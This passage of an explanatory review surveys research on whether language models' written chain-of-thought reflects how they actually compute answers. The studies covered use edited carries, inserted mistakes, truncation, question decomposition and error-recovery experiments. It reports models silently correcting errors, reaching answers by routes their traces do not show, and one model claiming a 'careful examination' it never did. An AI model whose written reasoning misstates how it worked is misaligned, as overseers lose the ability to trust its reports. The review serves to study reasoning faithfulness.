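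Some edits did not change the product the model wrote. While the model was multiplying 7967 by 1000, the researchers changed a carry from 0 to 9. The next digit in the working changed accordingly, but the model still wrote the correct product. It had apparently learned that multiplying by 1 means copying the number, and no longer used its working for that case. Shortcuts like this accounted for the largest group of failed edits. So even a model trained in one fixed procedure can use a written carry on one line but not on another.

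Zhu and colleagues also trained a version of the model on traces that left out words such as "carry" and "digit" and kept only the numbers and symbols, and it did about as well. In this task, the model needed the stored numbers but not the words that explain them to a reader.

### Carries at three stages of training

Most language models were not trained to write arithmetic in one fixed layout, so the carries in their working are harder to follow. In *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, Niall Dalton studied Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, an open model whose developers released copies from successive stages of training. The fine-tuned model learned from example answers. Further training on pairs of better and worse answers produced the preference-trained model, and practice on problems whose answers a program can check then produced the final model. All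 three added two-, four- and six-digit numbers.

Probes could read carries from inside the model, but only weakly. At the last token of the prompt, they identified the carry into a column 71% of the time in the fine-tuned model and 74% in the final one. Always guessing the more common value would have scored 57%. Two-thirds of the way through the trace, the probes scored 57% and 61%, little better than guessing. These scores are averaged over all layers, and each probe was trained on fewer than 200 problems, so better probes might find more. Dalton also warns that reading a value early doesn't mean the model has settled on it.

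Dalton then tried to flip the carry inside the model, using problems where a flip should change only one digit of the answer. Pushing the activity along the probe's direction had no measurable effect. Dalton next tried a search and swap like the one Sutter and colleagues tried on Llama. On 64 pairs kept out of the search, the swap produced the predicted answer in 1.6% of cases for the fine-tuned model and 12.5% for the final one, even though it swapped about half of the activity's dimensions. Copying over all the activity at eight tokens in a late layer never produced the predicted answer.

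As with the failed search on Llama, the interventions may have missed the place where the model holds the carry. A simpler possibility is that the model takes its carries from the written text. In the swapping experiment, the prompt already contained working like "Ones: 6 + 9 + carry 0 = 15; write 5 and carry 1", followed by a sentence giving the carry into the next column. The swap changed the activity at one point but left all of this text in place, so it should usually fail if the model relies on the text. Repeating the experiment without the written carries would help to distinguish between these explanations.

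### Exchanging traces and hiding lines

The evidence that Olmo uses its written steps comes mainly from two other experiments. In the first, Dalton gave each model traces that another model had written and asked for the final answer. On 77 problems, all three models did better with the final model's traces than with those from either earlier stage, and the source of the trace mattered more than which model read it.

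In a separate test on 100 problems, most with only two digits, both models scored higher without a trace than with one. The fine-tuned model answered 89% correctly after reading its own traces, 96% after reading the final model's, and 99% without any. The final model scored 91% with the fine-tuned model's traces, 95% with its own, and 98% without any.

Ten of the fine-tuned model's traces ended in a wrong answer to a problem that both models could solve unaided. Given these traces with the answer removed, the fine-tuned model gave the same wrong answer all ten times. The final model gave it seven times and recovered the right answer three times. The text clearly affected their answers, since both models got problems wrong that they could solve alone. But a finished trace often contains the total, or all of its digits, before the official answer, so the models may have copied the answer instead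 of calculating it.

The second experiment tests individual lines. Dalton stopped the model from attending to one line of a trace and measured how far its later predictions moved. If P is the model's set of probabilities for the next token when it can see the line, and Q the set when it can't, the size of the shift is

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) log [P(x) / Q(x)],

where the sum runs over every possible next token x. The shift is zero if hiding the line changes nothing. A line's score is its largest average effect on any single later step or on the answer.

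Lines that add a carry scored higher in the preference-trained and final models than in the fine-tuned one. Lines that only repeat the question scored low in all three. As in the puzzles with A and B, hiding a line mostly affected the lines soon after it. In the final model, it shifted the next line by an average of 1.42 and lines eleven or more places later by 0.02.

Those scores come from traces whose text Dalton held fixed. When the models wrote their own continuations, hiding the line that adds a carry did little more damage than hiding a random line. The line before it usually states the same carry, so the next test hid both lines. The final model's accuracy fell to 53.6% from 92.9%, compared with 78.6% with a random pair of lines hidden. Hiding both carry lines also caused errors in other digits and sometimes kept the model from finishing, so the missing carry can't account for all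 of the damage. Still, it appears that the model can get a carry from either line, and that a test that hides only one will make the written carry look unimportant.

### Sensitivity without accuracy

The preference-trained model reacted to carry lines about as strongly as the final model did, but writing out the steps didn't make it more accurate. On problems it finished both with and without a trace, it was right 80.8% of the time with a trace and 83.3% without one, a difference small enough to be chance. The final model's accuracy rose from 86.9% without a trace to 93.1% with one.

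D(P‖Q) measures how far the predictions move, whether or not they move towards the right answer, so there is no contradiction here. Suppose a model writes the correct carry 80% of the time, but would get it right 90% of the time if it ignored the trace and worked from the question. If it uses the written carry, its predictions are more sensitive to that line, but it gets the carry right 80% of the time instead of 90%. In general, relying on a written step improves accuracy only if the step is more reliable than what the model would have done without it.

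Something like this may be happening in the preference-trained model. Its traces were less useful than the final model's to every model that read them, so it had less to gain from depending on them. In the extreme case of the ten wrong traces, the models were highly sensitive to the text and would have done better to ignore it.

### A four-digit addition

The numbers in 4,736 + 2,859 end in 36 and 59, the two numbers in the Haiku example. To add them, a model might write these four lines and then answer 7,595.

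| Line of the trace | Digits from the question | Carry from the line above |
|---|---|---|
| Ones: 6 + 9 = 15, write 5, carry 1 | 6 and 9 | None |
| Tens: 3 + 5 + 1 = 9, write 9, carry 0 | 3 and 5 | 1 |
| Hundreds: 7 + 8 + 0 = 15, write 5, carry 1 | 7 and 8 | 0 |
| Thousands: 4 + 2 + 1 = 7, write 7 | 4 and 2 | 1 |

To test whether the tens line uses the carry from the ones line, we could change "carry 1" to "carry 0" and let the model continue. If it writes 3 + 5 + 0 = 8 and answers 7,585, it used the written carry. If it still writes 9, the result is hard to interpret, because the ones line still contains 15 and the model could have got the 1 from there. A better edit would change the whole line to "6 + 9 = 5, write 5, carry 0". If the model still writes 9, it must be getting the carry from somewhere other than the ones line, most likely from the 6 and the 9 in the question.

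Now suppose the better edit does change the answer to 7,585. Then the model computed something on the ones line, stored it in the text and used it on the tens line. The trace shows these same steps, so at this level it is a good description of what the model did.

The edit doesn't show how the model got 15 from 6 and 9. Haiku's two paths and GPT-J's circles would both produce the same line, and changing the carry afterwards would have the same effect in either case.

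Dalton used a tool that estimates which words an intermediate layer favors, and applied it to an Olmo model just before the model wrote the result of "6 + 8 + 1 = 15". At every stage of training, the layer favored 14 over 15. The network may add the two digits first and include the carry later, although the written line presents the sum as a single operation. This is weak evidence, because it comes from one example and the tool was fitted to an earlier version of the model.

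"I carried the 1" was a poor description of how Haiku added 36 and 59 in a single pass, but it would be accurate for a model that wrote the four lines above and whose tens digit changed when we edited the carry. If that model also wrote that it got 15 by counting up from 9, we would have no reason to believe that claim.

We could ask the model to write more steps. It might split the first line into "6 + 4 = 10" and "10 + 5 = 15", and an experimenter could then change the 10 and see whether the 15 changed too. That would let us test one more step, but the model would still get from 6 + 4 to 10 inside the network.

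## Inserting a mistake and letting the model continue

When Zhu and colleagues changed a written carry, they could predict the wrong product that should follow, because their model always used the same layout. Most traces are ordinary prose, and it is harder to predict how a wrong sentence should affect the answer. In 2023, Lanham and colleagues tried a test that works on almost any trace. They replaced one sentence with a mistaken version, let the model write the rest, and checked whether it still gave the same answer.

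### A mistake about televisions

The team tested an assistant model with 175 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, on multiple-choice questions from eight standard collections. They gathered 100 traces for each question and split each trace into sentences, with an average of four per trace.

In one question from AQuA, a collection of algebra problems, 30% of an invented people called the Huhulians own at least one television, and 24% of those owners have at least four. The task is to find the percentage of all Huhulians who own at least four. The model multiplied 0.24 by 0.3 to get 7.2%, which was option D.

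The researchers created mistakes using a model of the same size that lacked the assistant training. They showed it the question, one sentence from the trace and three examples of the task, and asked for a version of the sentence with at least one error. They estimated that this produced a plausible mistake at least 80% of the time. In this case, the new sentence gave the share of television owners with four or more sets as 20%.

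The researchers then deleted the rest of the trace and had the first model continue. It wrote that 20% of 30% is 6%. None of the options was 6%, so it chose C, 4.67%, and gave C again when the researchers asked for its final answer. The figure in the question was still 24%, but the model had used the 20% in the trace.

Lanham and colleagues write that when a mistake leads to a number that isn't among the options, the model often picks the closest one. They cite this case as an example, but 7.2 (option D) is closer to 6 than 4.67 is. Multiple-choice options can hide the effect of a mistake. If the model had picked the closest option here, it would have answered D again, and the test would have recorded no change even though the mistake had affected every later step.

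### The area over the curve

The researchers plotted how often the answer stayed the same against how much of the trace came before the mistake. Their score is the area over the curve, up to the 100% level. If mistakes never change the answer, the score is 0.

Suppose we test a batch of four-sentence traces. A mistake in the first sentence changes 60% of the answers, one in the second changes 50%, one in the third 30% and one in the fourth 10%. Those sentences begin 0%, 25%, 50% and 75% of the way through the trace. If we end the curve at 100%, where there is no mistake and so no change, and join the points with straight lines, the area is

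0.25 × [(0.6 + 0.5)/2 + (0.5 + 0.3)/2 + (0.3 + 0.1)/2 + (0.1 + 0)/2] = 0.30.

For each task, Lanham and colleagues calculated a score for every length of trace and averaged these scores, giving more weight to the common lengths. The result is different from the percentage of answers that changed, which averages 37.5% over the four positions.

They also ran a truncation test, cutting the trace off after a given sentence and asking the model for its answer immediately. They calculated the truncation score in the same way, from how often the model gave the same answer as with the full trace. The table shows both scores and the model's accuracy.

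| Task | Mistake score | Truncation score | Accuracy without a trace | Accuracy with a trace | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra) | 0.52 | 0.44 | 28% | 43% | 15.3 |
| LogiQA (logic) | 0.31 | 0.26 | 42% | 43% | 1.0 |
| HellaSwag (completing a text) | 0.23 | 0.12 | 71% | 66% | −4.7 |
| MMLU (exams in 57 subjects) | 0.21 | 0.12 | 68% | 71% | 3.8 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 0.20 | 0.11 | 59% | 63% | 4.4 |
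| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 0.15 | 0.07 | 82% | 84% | 2.7 |
| ARC Challenge (harder school science) | 0.11 | 0.05 | 88% | 90% | 2.3 |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 0.07 | 0.02 | 96% | 96% | 0.8 |

Mistakes affected the model's answers most on the tasks it did badly without a trace. Lanham and colleagues suggest that it relied on its reasoning more when it couldn't answer unaided. But the scores have little to do with how much the trace improved accuracy. LogiQA has the second-highest score, but writing a trace improved accuracy by only one point. On HellaSwag, traces made the model less accurate, and mistakes in them still changed its answers more often than on MMLU. As with the preference-trained Olmo model, an answer can depend on a trace that doesn't improve accuracy.

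Some of these changes would have happened without the mistake. The model chooses its words partly at random, and in this test it rewrites everything after the altered sentence, so it can reach a different answer by chance. Lanham and colleagues plot the rate of chance agreement for another test, in which they reworded the trace, but don't subtract it from the mistake scores. Chance probably matters most on AQuA, where the model was right less than half the time.

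In the truncation test, the model writes no new reasoning, and scores are 0.05 to 0.11 lower on every task than when a mistake is inserted. Chance may explain part of that gap, but a false statement could also affect the answer more than a missing one. Regenerating the rest of the trace with the original sentence kept would show how much of the gap is due to chance.

### Larger models

Lanham and colleagues also compared models of different sizes. Running the full tests on all of them would have taken too much computing, so they counted how often each model gave the same answer with a trace as without one. On seven of the eight tasks, the 175-billion-parameter model gave the same answer both ways more often than the 13-billion-parameter model. On addition problems, larger models also did so more often, and all models did so more often on easier sums. They concluded that larger and more capable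 models produce less faithful reasoning on most of these tasks.

But accuracy alone can produce this kind of agreement. On ARC Easy, the largest model was right about 96% of the time both with and without a trace. It must therefore have given the same correct answer both times on at least 92% of the questions, whether or not it used its traces.

In *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy*, Bentham, Stringham and Marasović (2024) repeated the comparison with three families of open models. Larger Llama 2 models also kept their answers more often. Among the much smaller Pythia models, much of the agreement came from choosing the same letter whatever the options said. To correct for this, the researchers shuffled the options, counted how often a model still chose the same letter, and divided the original agreement rate by that figure.

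A model that always answers A scores 1/1 = 1. A capable model might give the same answer with and without a trace 90% of the time, but keep the same letter only 25% of the time after the answer options are shuffled, for a score of 0.9/0.25 = 3.6. The corrected scores correlated closely with accuracy (R² = 0.74, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship), so Bentham and colleagues doubt that the measure is a good test of faithfulness.

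Part of that correlation seems to be built into the correction. A model that knows the right answer will choose it under its new letter, which makes the denominator smaller. Still, the original finding is weaker evidence that large models ignore the traces they write than that they need traces less often.

### Splitting the question

If models rely too little on ordinary traces, a different format might help. In *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning*, Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) had an early version of Claude break questions into smaller ones. For example, to determine whether The Shins formed before Paramore, the model writes questions about when each band formed, answers 1996 and 2004, and concludes that The Shins formed first.

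The researchers tried this in two ways. In the simpler version, the model writes all the smaller questions and their answers in one text. In the other, called factored decomposition, it answers each smaller question in a fresh conversation, without seeing the original question, and then uses those answers to reach a conclusion. They used 1,200 questions from four collections and put mistakes at three random places in each trace.

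| | Ordinary trace | Smaller questions in one text | Smaller questions in separate conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 86.0% | 85.6% | 81.8% |
| Answers changed by a mistake | 9.6% | 28.7% | 33.6% |
| Truncation score (out of 100) | 10.8 | 11.7 | 20.5 |
| Points of accuracy lost when the user suggests a wrong answer | 21.3 | 29.1 | 9.2 |

Radhakrishnan and colleagues conclude that both methods make a model's stated reasoning more faithful. Like Jacovi and Goldberg, they call stated reasoning faithful if it reflects the model's actual reasoning. The evidence is much stronger for using separate conversations, which did best on all three tests of the reasoning but made answers somewhat less accurate. Splitting the question within one text tripled the effect of inserted mistakes, but it barely changed the truncation score and made the model easier to sway with a wrong suggestion.

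The format may also affect how much a mistake can change the answer. Changing 1996 to 2006 should flip the answer about the bands, but changing it to 1998 should not, because The Shins still came first. An ordinary trace may contain more sentences that only introduce the topic, where an error would not affect the answer. The rise from 9.6% to 28.7% could come partly from a larger share of sentences that matter, and not only from the model relying more on them. These percentages are not comparable with the area scores of Lanham and colleagues, which are averages over all positions and lengths of trace.

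### When the answer stays the same

If we insert "4 × 6 = 26" into the pen problem and the model still answers 29, it may have taken the direct route.

But the model may also have repaired the error. It could write "Wait, 4 × 6 is 24", or correct the error silently by writing "24 + 5 = 29" on the next line. The final answer might then depend entirely on the trace, but not on the sentence we changed. This can happen because we let the model continue. If we kept the later steps fixed instead, the model couldn't write a correction, but it would be reading a trace that contradicts itself.

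The answer may also stay the same because the changed sentence is irrelevant to the problem. If the trace says the boxes are blue and we change that to red, even a model that relies on every calculation in the trace should still answer 29.

A score alone can't distinguish these cases, so *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (Jia and Mu, 2026) examined what models wrote after the mistake, using questions they had answered correctly before. In the main experiments, on Google's Gemma 2 9B, 72% of the answers stayed correct. A second language model sorted these into self-corrections, where Gemma's text acknowledged the error, and silent bypasses, where it continued with the right reasoning without mentioning the error.

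The judge labelled 4% of the unchanged cases silent bypasses under one wording of its instructions and 89% under another. Two people who independently sorted 500 continuations were far more consistent, agreeing on 97% of them. But when a continuation is a silent bypass, even a careful reader can't tell from the text whether the model ignored the mistake or noticed it and recalculated without comment.

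Shen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *FaithCoT-Bench*, asked whether the mistake test could identify individual unfaithful traces. They had two experts label about 1,000 traces and compared the test's verdicts with those labels using the F1 score, which is 100 when the test flags exactly the traces the experts flagged. On Llama 3.1 8B's algebra traces, the mistake test scored 66.7, compared with 37.4 for random guessing. On GPT-4o-mini's biology traces, it scored 15.4, compared with 37.5 for guessing.

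Shen and colleagues explain that algebra steps depend closely on one another, while a mistake in a biology trace often falls in a side remark. This fits the blue boxes example. But their experts judged faithfulness from visible signs such as skipped steps, since nobody could observe the models' actual reasoning. A low score might mean that the test failed, the labels were wrong, or both.

### When the answer changes

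A changed answer is stronger evidence of a causal role, as long as it isn't due to chance. Checking whether the new answer is the one the mistake leads to helps rule that out. In the pen problem, the mistake leads to 31. If the model answers 17 instead, the inserted sentence may only have disrupted its reasoning. The area score counts both answers as changes.

Jia and Mu found some evidence that models use the inserted content. On hard arithmetic problems, changing a number in Gemma's trace led to a wrong answer 64.5% of the time. Inserting a misleading remark in words did so only 18.6% of the time, so disruption alone can't explain most of the errors. On easier grade-school word problems, changing a number led to a wrong answer only 3.9% of the time, which supports the earlier finding that mistakes matter more on harder tasks.

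Even a change from 29 to 31 doesn't show descriptive match, because it doesn't show how the model got the original 24. Jia and Mu say they test whether the trace constrains the answer, not whether it reflects the internal computation. Lanham and colleagues say a key limitation of their work is that they have no independent way to see the model's real reasoning.

### Reasoning models

Lanham and Radhakrishnan and their colleagues tested models from 2023, which wrote short traces. Developers have since trained reasoning models, which write much longer traces and often check their work or start again. Inserted mistakes seem to change their answers less often. Jia and Mu's tests included a small reasoning model, a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. Across three sets of questions, mistakes led it to a wrong answer in 3% to 17% of cases, compared with 12% to 66% for Llama 3.1 8B.

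von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, tested nine open reasoning models on problems in mathematics, science and logic. Another model wrote a plausible but wrong next step, and the reasoning model carried on from there. On the logic problems, QwQ-32B still answered correctly 99.8% of the time after one wrong step, and 99.1% after five, with a paragraph of its own reasoning between each. The smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, managed only 63.4% after one wrong step and 45.6% after five.

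These models often corrected the inserted mistake in the trace. In normal traces, about 15% of sentences expressed doubt about the reasoning so far. That share rose sharply after an inserted error and returned to normal within about five sentences. After a false statement about multiplying by 9, for example, one model wrote "Wait, no, that's not quite right" and returned to the problem. For eight of the nine models, wrong steps made traces between 9% and 32% longer. An unchanged answer from a reasoning model is therefore poor evidence that the answer didn't depend on the trace, since the model may have needed the extra text to recover.

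von Recum and colleagues call expressions of doubt a central part of recovery. Their own follow-up suggests that the word itself does little in this case. Adding "Wait" after a wrong step increased the share of problems that models mostly solved by less than one percentage point, though there was little room for improvement.

The high recovery rates also depend on the choice of problems. To make sure that errors came from the interventions, the researchers kept only problems that all the models, including the smallest, had solved. These were presumably easy for QwQ-32B, and mistakes do less harm on easy problems. *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning* (2025), by contrast, reports that an error at the very start of the reasoning could substantially reduce the accuracy of the final answer. Its experiment began the model's reasoning with a step that contained everything needed for the solution,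 but with the resulting number changed by 1 or 10.

A better test specifies in advance what should happen if the model uses the mistake and what should happen if it rejects it. Xiong, Qi and colleagues (2025) did this with multiple-choice questions in *Measuring the Faithfulness of Thinking Drafts in Large Reasoning Models*. In the middle of a trace, they inserted a restatement of the options with the letters shifted by one, so that A became B. They counted the response as faithful if the model accepted the new list and changed its letter, or if it openly rejected the list and kept the old letter.

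On graduate-level science questions, QwQ-32B did one or the other 40% of the time when the inserted list read as a normal next step. The rate rose to 69% when the list was part of a re-check of earlier work. Xiong and colleagues suggest that models sometimes overlook a routine step and continue with their earlier reasoning, while a re-check prompts them to look again. If so, reasoning models sometimes ignore part of a trace, and the effect of a mistake depends on how the text presents it.

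Another way to distinguish repair from neglect is to hide the question. In one version of the test in *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026), the model must write its final answer from the corrupted trace alone. If the answer is right, the model can't have taken it directly from the question at that point, so the trace must contain enough to recover it.

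## Right answers after wrong steps

A trace that contains an error can still end in the right answer for several reasons, and only some of them show that the model got the answer some way other than the written steps. The table lists five, using the pen problem, where 4 boxes of 6 pens and 5 loose pens make 29 pens.

| | What the model writes | Did the answer depend on the error? |
|---|---|---|
| Announced correction | "4 × 6 = 26. Wait, that's 24. 24 + 5 = 29." | No, and the text shows the repair |
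| Silent correction | "4 × 6 = 26. 24 + 5 = 29." | No |
| Recall | "4 × 6 = 26. 26 + 5 = 29," because the answer was in its training text | No |
| Cancelling errors | "4 × 6 = 26. There are 3 loose pens. 26 + 3 = 29." | Yes |
| Error in an unneeded step | "The boxes are red. 4 × 6 = 24. 24 + 5 = 29," when the boxes are blue | No, but no correct solution would use that step |

As with inserted mistakes, the answer after a correction may depend entirely on the corrected text, so an announced correction is no reason to suspect that the model reached the answer another way. A silent correction shows that the model got the 24 from somewhere other than the line above, most likely by multiplying again from the question. The model bypassed that step, but it may still have relied on the rest of the trace.

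The step "26 + 5 = 29" is stronger evidence. No written step leads to 29, so unless the answer was luck, the model either computed the total internally from the question or recalled it. The text looks the same in both cases, but changing the question would help to tell them apart. With 8 loose pens, a model that computes the total should answer 32, while one that recalls it may still answer 29.

Cancelling errors and errors in unneeded steps are no evidence of another route.

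### Recovering from an inserted error

Yee and colleagues measured how often GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 70B recover from an error, using four sets of arithmetic word problems. For each model and set, they sampled 300 problems that the model had answered correctly. They changed one number in each trace, deleted everything after it and let the model continue. They discarded cases where the error would not have made the answer wrong, such as errors in unneeded steps.

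Three students then sorted the recoveries into five kinds. Yee and colleagues call a recovery faithful if the model points out the error, redoes the calculation without comment, or just states the right value. They call it unfaithful if the model writes something incoherent or reaches the right answer with no sign of a repair. Their faithful recoveries therefore include some silent corrections, and their tables don't count announced corrections separately. "Visible" and "hidden" are better names for the two groups, and the hidden recoveries are the ones that resemble "26 + 5 = 29".

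In the first experiment, the team added either 1 or 101 to the correct number. The table shows recoveries as a percentage of all responses.

| Model | Problems | Visible, +1 | Visible, +101 | Hidden, +1 | Hidden, +101 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | MultiArith | 72 | 96 | 5 | 4 |
| GPT-4 | ASDiv | 47 | 86 | 29 | 11 |
| GPT-4 | SVAMP | 52 | 86 | 21 | 7 |
| GPT-4 | GSM8K | 51 | 81 | 28 | 17 |
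| Claude 3 Opus | MultiArith | 5 | 3 | 63 | 93 |
| Claude 3 Opus | ASDiv | 3 | 2 | 61 | 85 |
| Claude 3 Opus | SVAMP | 1 | 1 | 57 | 82 |
| Claude 3 Opus | GSM8K | 3 | 2 | 65 | 88 |
| Llama 3 70B | MultiArith | 7 | 18 | 39 | 74 |
| Llama 3 70B | ASDiv | 7 | 22 | 49 | 70 |
| Llama 3 70B | SVAMP | 2 | 19 | 60 | 74 |
| Llama 3 70B | GSM8K | 3 | 7 | 29 | 72 |

All three models recovered more often from the larger error, presumably because 125 is a less plausible result for 4 × 6 than 25 and so was easier to detect. GPT-4 usually corrected the error in the text, and more often when the error was large. Claude recovered about as often as GPT-4 but almost never corrected the error in the text.

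In the second experiment, the researchers made the trace look less reliable by randomly replacing ten characters before the error, leaving the numbers unchanged. Claude had recovered from 62% to 70% of errors in clean text, depending on the problem set. With the typos, it recovered from at least 98.5% on every set, and the repair was visible in no more than 1.4% of responses. Perhaps the typos led Claude to ignore the trace and work from the question, but the experiment can't confirm that. GPT-4 and Llama also recovered more often, GPT-4 mainly through visible repairs and Llama through hidden ones.

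Yee and colleagues also asked the models to notice and fix any mistakes. Claude's visible recoveries rose from 2–4% to 12–17%. The request had a much smaller effect on its total recovery rate than the typos did.

The third experiment, on GPT-4 alone, varied how much evidence the trace contained for the right number. When the wrong number should have been a copy of an earlier one, GPT-4 could look it up, and it recovered 95% to 99% of the time. When the number was the result of a new calculation, it recovered 74% to 79% of the time. When the same wrong result appeared twice, so that the trace seemed to confirm it, the rate was only 26% to 54%. Visible recoveries became rarer as the evidence weakened on all four problem sets. Hidden recoveries followed no such pattern. When the error appeared twice instead of once, they rose from 21% to 41% on SVAMP but fell from 27% to 14% on GSM8K.

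One of the repeated errors shows that a model can correct a number in one place but not in another. Carmen has $100, Samantha has $25 more than Carmen, and Daisy has $50 more than Samantha. The altered trace gives Samantha $123 instead of $125. The model used the wrong amount to calculate that Daisy has $173, but used the right amount for Samantha when it added up all three, writing 100 + 125 + 173 = 398. The total should be 400, so this doesn't count as a recovery, even though the model silently corrected Samantha's amount.

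### One mechanism or two?

Yee and colleagues conclude that models have two distinct modes of reasoning, one that the text shows and one that it doesn't fully capture. They borrow their argument from psychology, where researchers infer that two abilities have separate causes if an injury damages one and spares the other. If a single process produced every recovery, and chance decided whether the repair appeared in the text, then a change that made recovery more common should increase visible and hidden recoveries by the same proportion.

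For GPT-4 on GSM8K, the share of recoveries that involved a visible repair rose from 64% for small errors to 83% for large ones. For Claude, the share fell from 4% to 2%. This is good evidence against the simplest version of a single process.

But a single process could have two stages, detecting an error and then commenting on it. A large error might make GPT-4 more likely to do both. Asking Llama to fix mistakes increased its visible recoveries on all four problem sets, but had no detectable effect on how often it recovered overall. The request may have made Llama write out some repairs that it would otherwise have made without showing them.

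In Yee and colleagues' table for error size, both kinds of recovery increased for Llama, which contradicts their claim that whatever increased one kind decreased the other. On GSM8K, the share of Llama's recoveries that showed the repair rose only from 8% to 9%, about what we would expect from a single process. When the researchers stopped counting incoherent text as unfaithful, the effects of the typos on GPT-4's two kinds of recovery no longer differed significantly. For the request to fix mistakes, GPT-4's difference wasn't significant under either definition. The experiments show that a change can have different effects on how often a model recovers and how often it shows the repair, but they don't establish that there are two modes of reasoning.

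### Errors that models make themselves

In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2026) looked in unedited traces for silent corrections, which are errors that a later step fixes without acknowledgement. They collected answers from five models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek V3, to about 23,000 mathematics and physics problems, then used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to check the correct responses. It flagged at most 0.12% of any model's correct responses on GSM8K, and between 0.22% and 2.14% on the two harder problem sets.

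The researchers report a negative result, since they found no evidence of silent correction beyond cases where the model had probably seen the question during training. They offer what they call minimal evidence for that explanation, showing that Gemini 2.0 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet could recite details of old problems from the Putnam, a university mathematics competition. Those are different models and different problems from the ones with the flagged errors.

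The examples they publish are a mixture:

- Bernadette's drive takes 16 minutes, Wayne's takes 4, and she wants to arrive 5 minutes before him. Claude 3.5 Sonnet first writes that she must leave 9 minutes before he arrives. It then works out 21 minutes without acknowledging that its earlier figure was wrong, and correctly concludes that she should leave 17 minutes before he does. This is a silent correction, but the trace contains a complete derivation of the answer.
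- Llama 3.3 70B makes an odd remark about standing one foot beyond the reach of a dragon's flames, and never uses it. This is an error in an unneeded step.
- Gemini 1.5 Pro has to count the plants in a garden where one weed has been left to grow. It should add 1 for the weed. Instead it reasons that pulling two weeds revives two plants, takes one away, and adds 1. The errors may have cancelled by luck, or the model may have remembered the total.
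- DeepSeek V3 gets a price of −60 for a banana, writes that a price can't be negative, and uses 60. The judge counted this as an unacknowledged change, although the model had explained it in the text.

So even the small percentages include some cases that provide little evidence about hidden computation. The judge may also have missed silent corrections, so the true rate could be higher or lower.

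Even if recall explains the remaining cases, the model still reached those answers by some means other than the written steps. The result is negative only in that it gives no evidence of silent correction on problems new to the model.

Arcuschin and colleagues found another kind of wrong step before right answers. One Putnam problem asks for which values of n the equation 2aⁿ + 3bⁿ = 4cⁿ has solutions in positive whole numbers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet tried one example for n = 2, which failed, and then wrote that careful examination had ruled out every n above 1. The answer, n = 1, is correct, but the trace doesn't prove it. The researchers confirmed steps like this in 13 of the 69 problems that Claude answered correctly without extended thinking, and in 2 of the 172 that DeepSeek R1 answered correctly. They also found such steps in problems from a 2024 exam held after the models' training data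 ended, so recall of known answers is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

These shortcuts don't require a hidden proof either. When the researchers ran the same problems again, 17 of 26 new responses contained a shortcut, and only 5 of those reached the right answer. A model that guesses from a few cases will sometimes be right, so keeping only the right answers makes its guesses look better informed than they were.

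*The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) classifies the errors in 24 traces, from a total of 237, that ended in correct answers. In eight, the model openly repaired the error or made it in a line of thought it was only exploring. Seven errors concerned side claims, and seven were slips in calculation or algebra that didn't affect the conclusion. Only two traces had a serious flaw in the argument for the answer, and in both the model seems to have been lucky. The sample is too small to give reliable rates, but it shows that many naturally occurring errors may be harmless even if the model does no hidden calculation.

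### What GRACE counts as a wrong step

The figure is much higher in *GRACE* (Pham, Le and Luu, 2026), a collection of traces in which models had to answer from supplied documents. Of the traces with at least one "unfaithful" step, 49.5% still ended in the right answer.

Pham and colleagues call a step faithful to the context if everything it adds is stated in the documents or follows from them. They distinguish this from whether the step reflects the model's internal process. Their definition is similar to that of support, except that a true statement fails if it relies on outside knowledge.

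They describe two ways such traces reach the right answer. In the first, the model uses a fact learned in training. When asked for the main airport in the city of a footballer's team, Qwen3.5-27B wrote that the club IF Brommapojkarna is based in Bromma, a district of Stockholm. This is true but not in the documents, so the annotators marked the step as unfaithful. The model then correctly answered Stockholm Arlanda. Nothing suggests that it ignored this step, and it may well have needed the fact to choose the city.

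The second way is self-correction. One passage defines fraud as selling an item that you know to be defective while telling the buyer it is sound. It then calls Wilton's sale of a bicycle fraud, although he knew very little about the bicycle's condition. Qwen3-8B first wrote that the case fits the definition. It then wrote that knowing little about a bicycle is different from knowing that it is defective, and it chose the right criticism of the argument. The model never called its first step a mistake, but its second step explicitly contradicted it, so the final answer follows from the text.

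Neither example is evidence of a hidden route. The 49.5% figure is also not an estimate of how often models recover in ordinary use, because Pham and colleagues selected traces that three AI judges had disagreed about, to make a difficult test for programs that detect errors. Borderline steps like these are likely to include many that do little harm.

### Information about the right answer in wrong traces

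In *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States*, Mehrafarin, Parekh and Konstas (2026) studied the reverse case, in which the trace ends in a wrong answer. If the network still contains the information needed for the right answer, that might explain how models at other times reach a right answer after wrong steps without writing a correction.

Researchers gave Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B the 1,319 test problems in GSM8K twice, once asking for steps and once asking only for the number. Llama was right 84.6% of the time with steps and 8.7% without. The researchers then copied Llama's internal activity at one token of the trace into the same layer at the end of the number-only prompt and let the model continue. They repeated this for every token of the trace in about half of the layers. For 99.5% of problems, at least one copy led to the right answer. The exceptions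 were six of the roughly 200 problems Llama had got wrong with steps.

"At least one" is a very lenient standard. An average trace had 179 tokens, so each problem allowed nearly 3,000 attempts. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of N succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)ᴺ.

With p = 0.001 and N = 2,900, that is about 94%. This is only a rough guide because the real attempts aren't independent, but it shows how little each copy needs to contribute.

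To check whether the copied activity mattered, Mehrafarin and colleagues took about 65,000 successful copies from 100 problems and replaced each with random activity of the same overall strength. Only 20.7% still gave the right answer, so the content of the copies mattered in most cases. But 20.7% of 65,000 is about 135 successes per problem on average, so random activity might also have passed the "at least one" test on many of the problems. The 99.5% would be much easier to interpret if the paper had reported how many problems random activity recovered.

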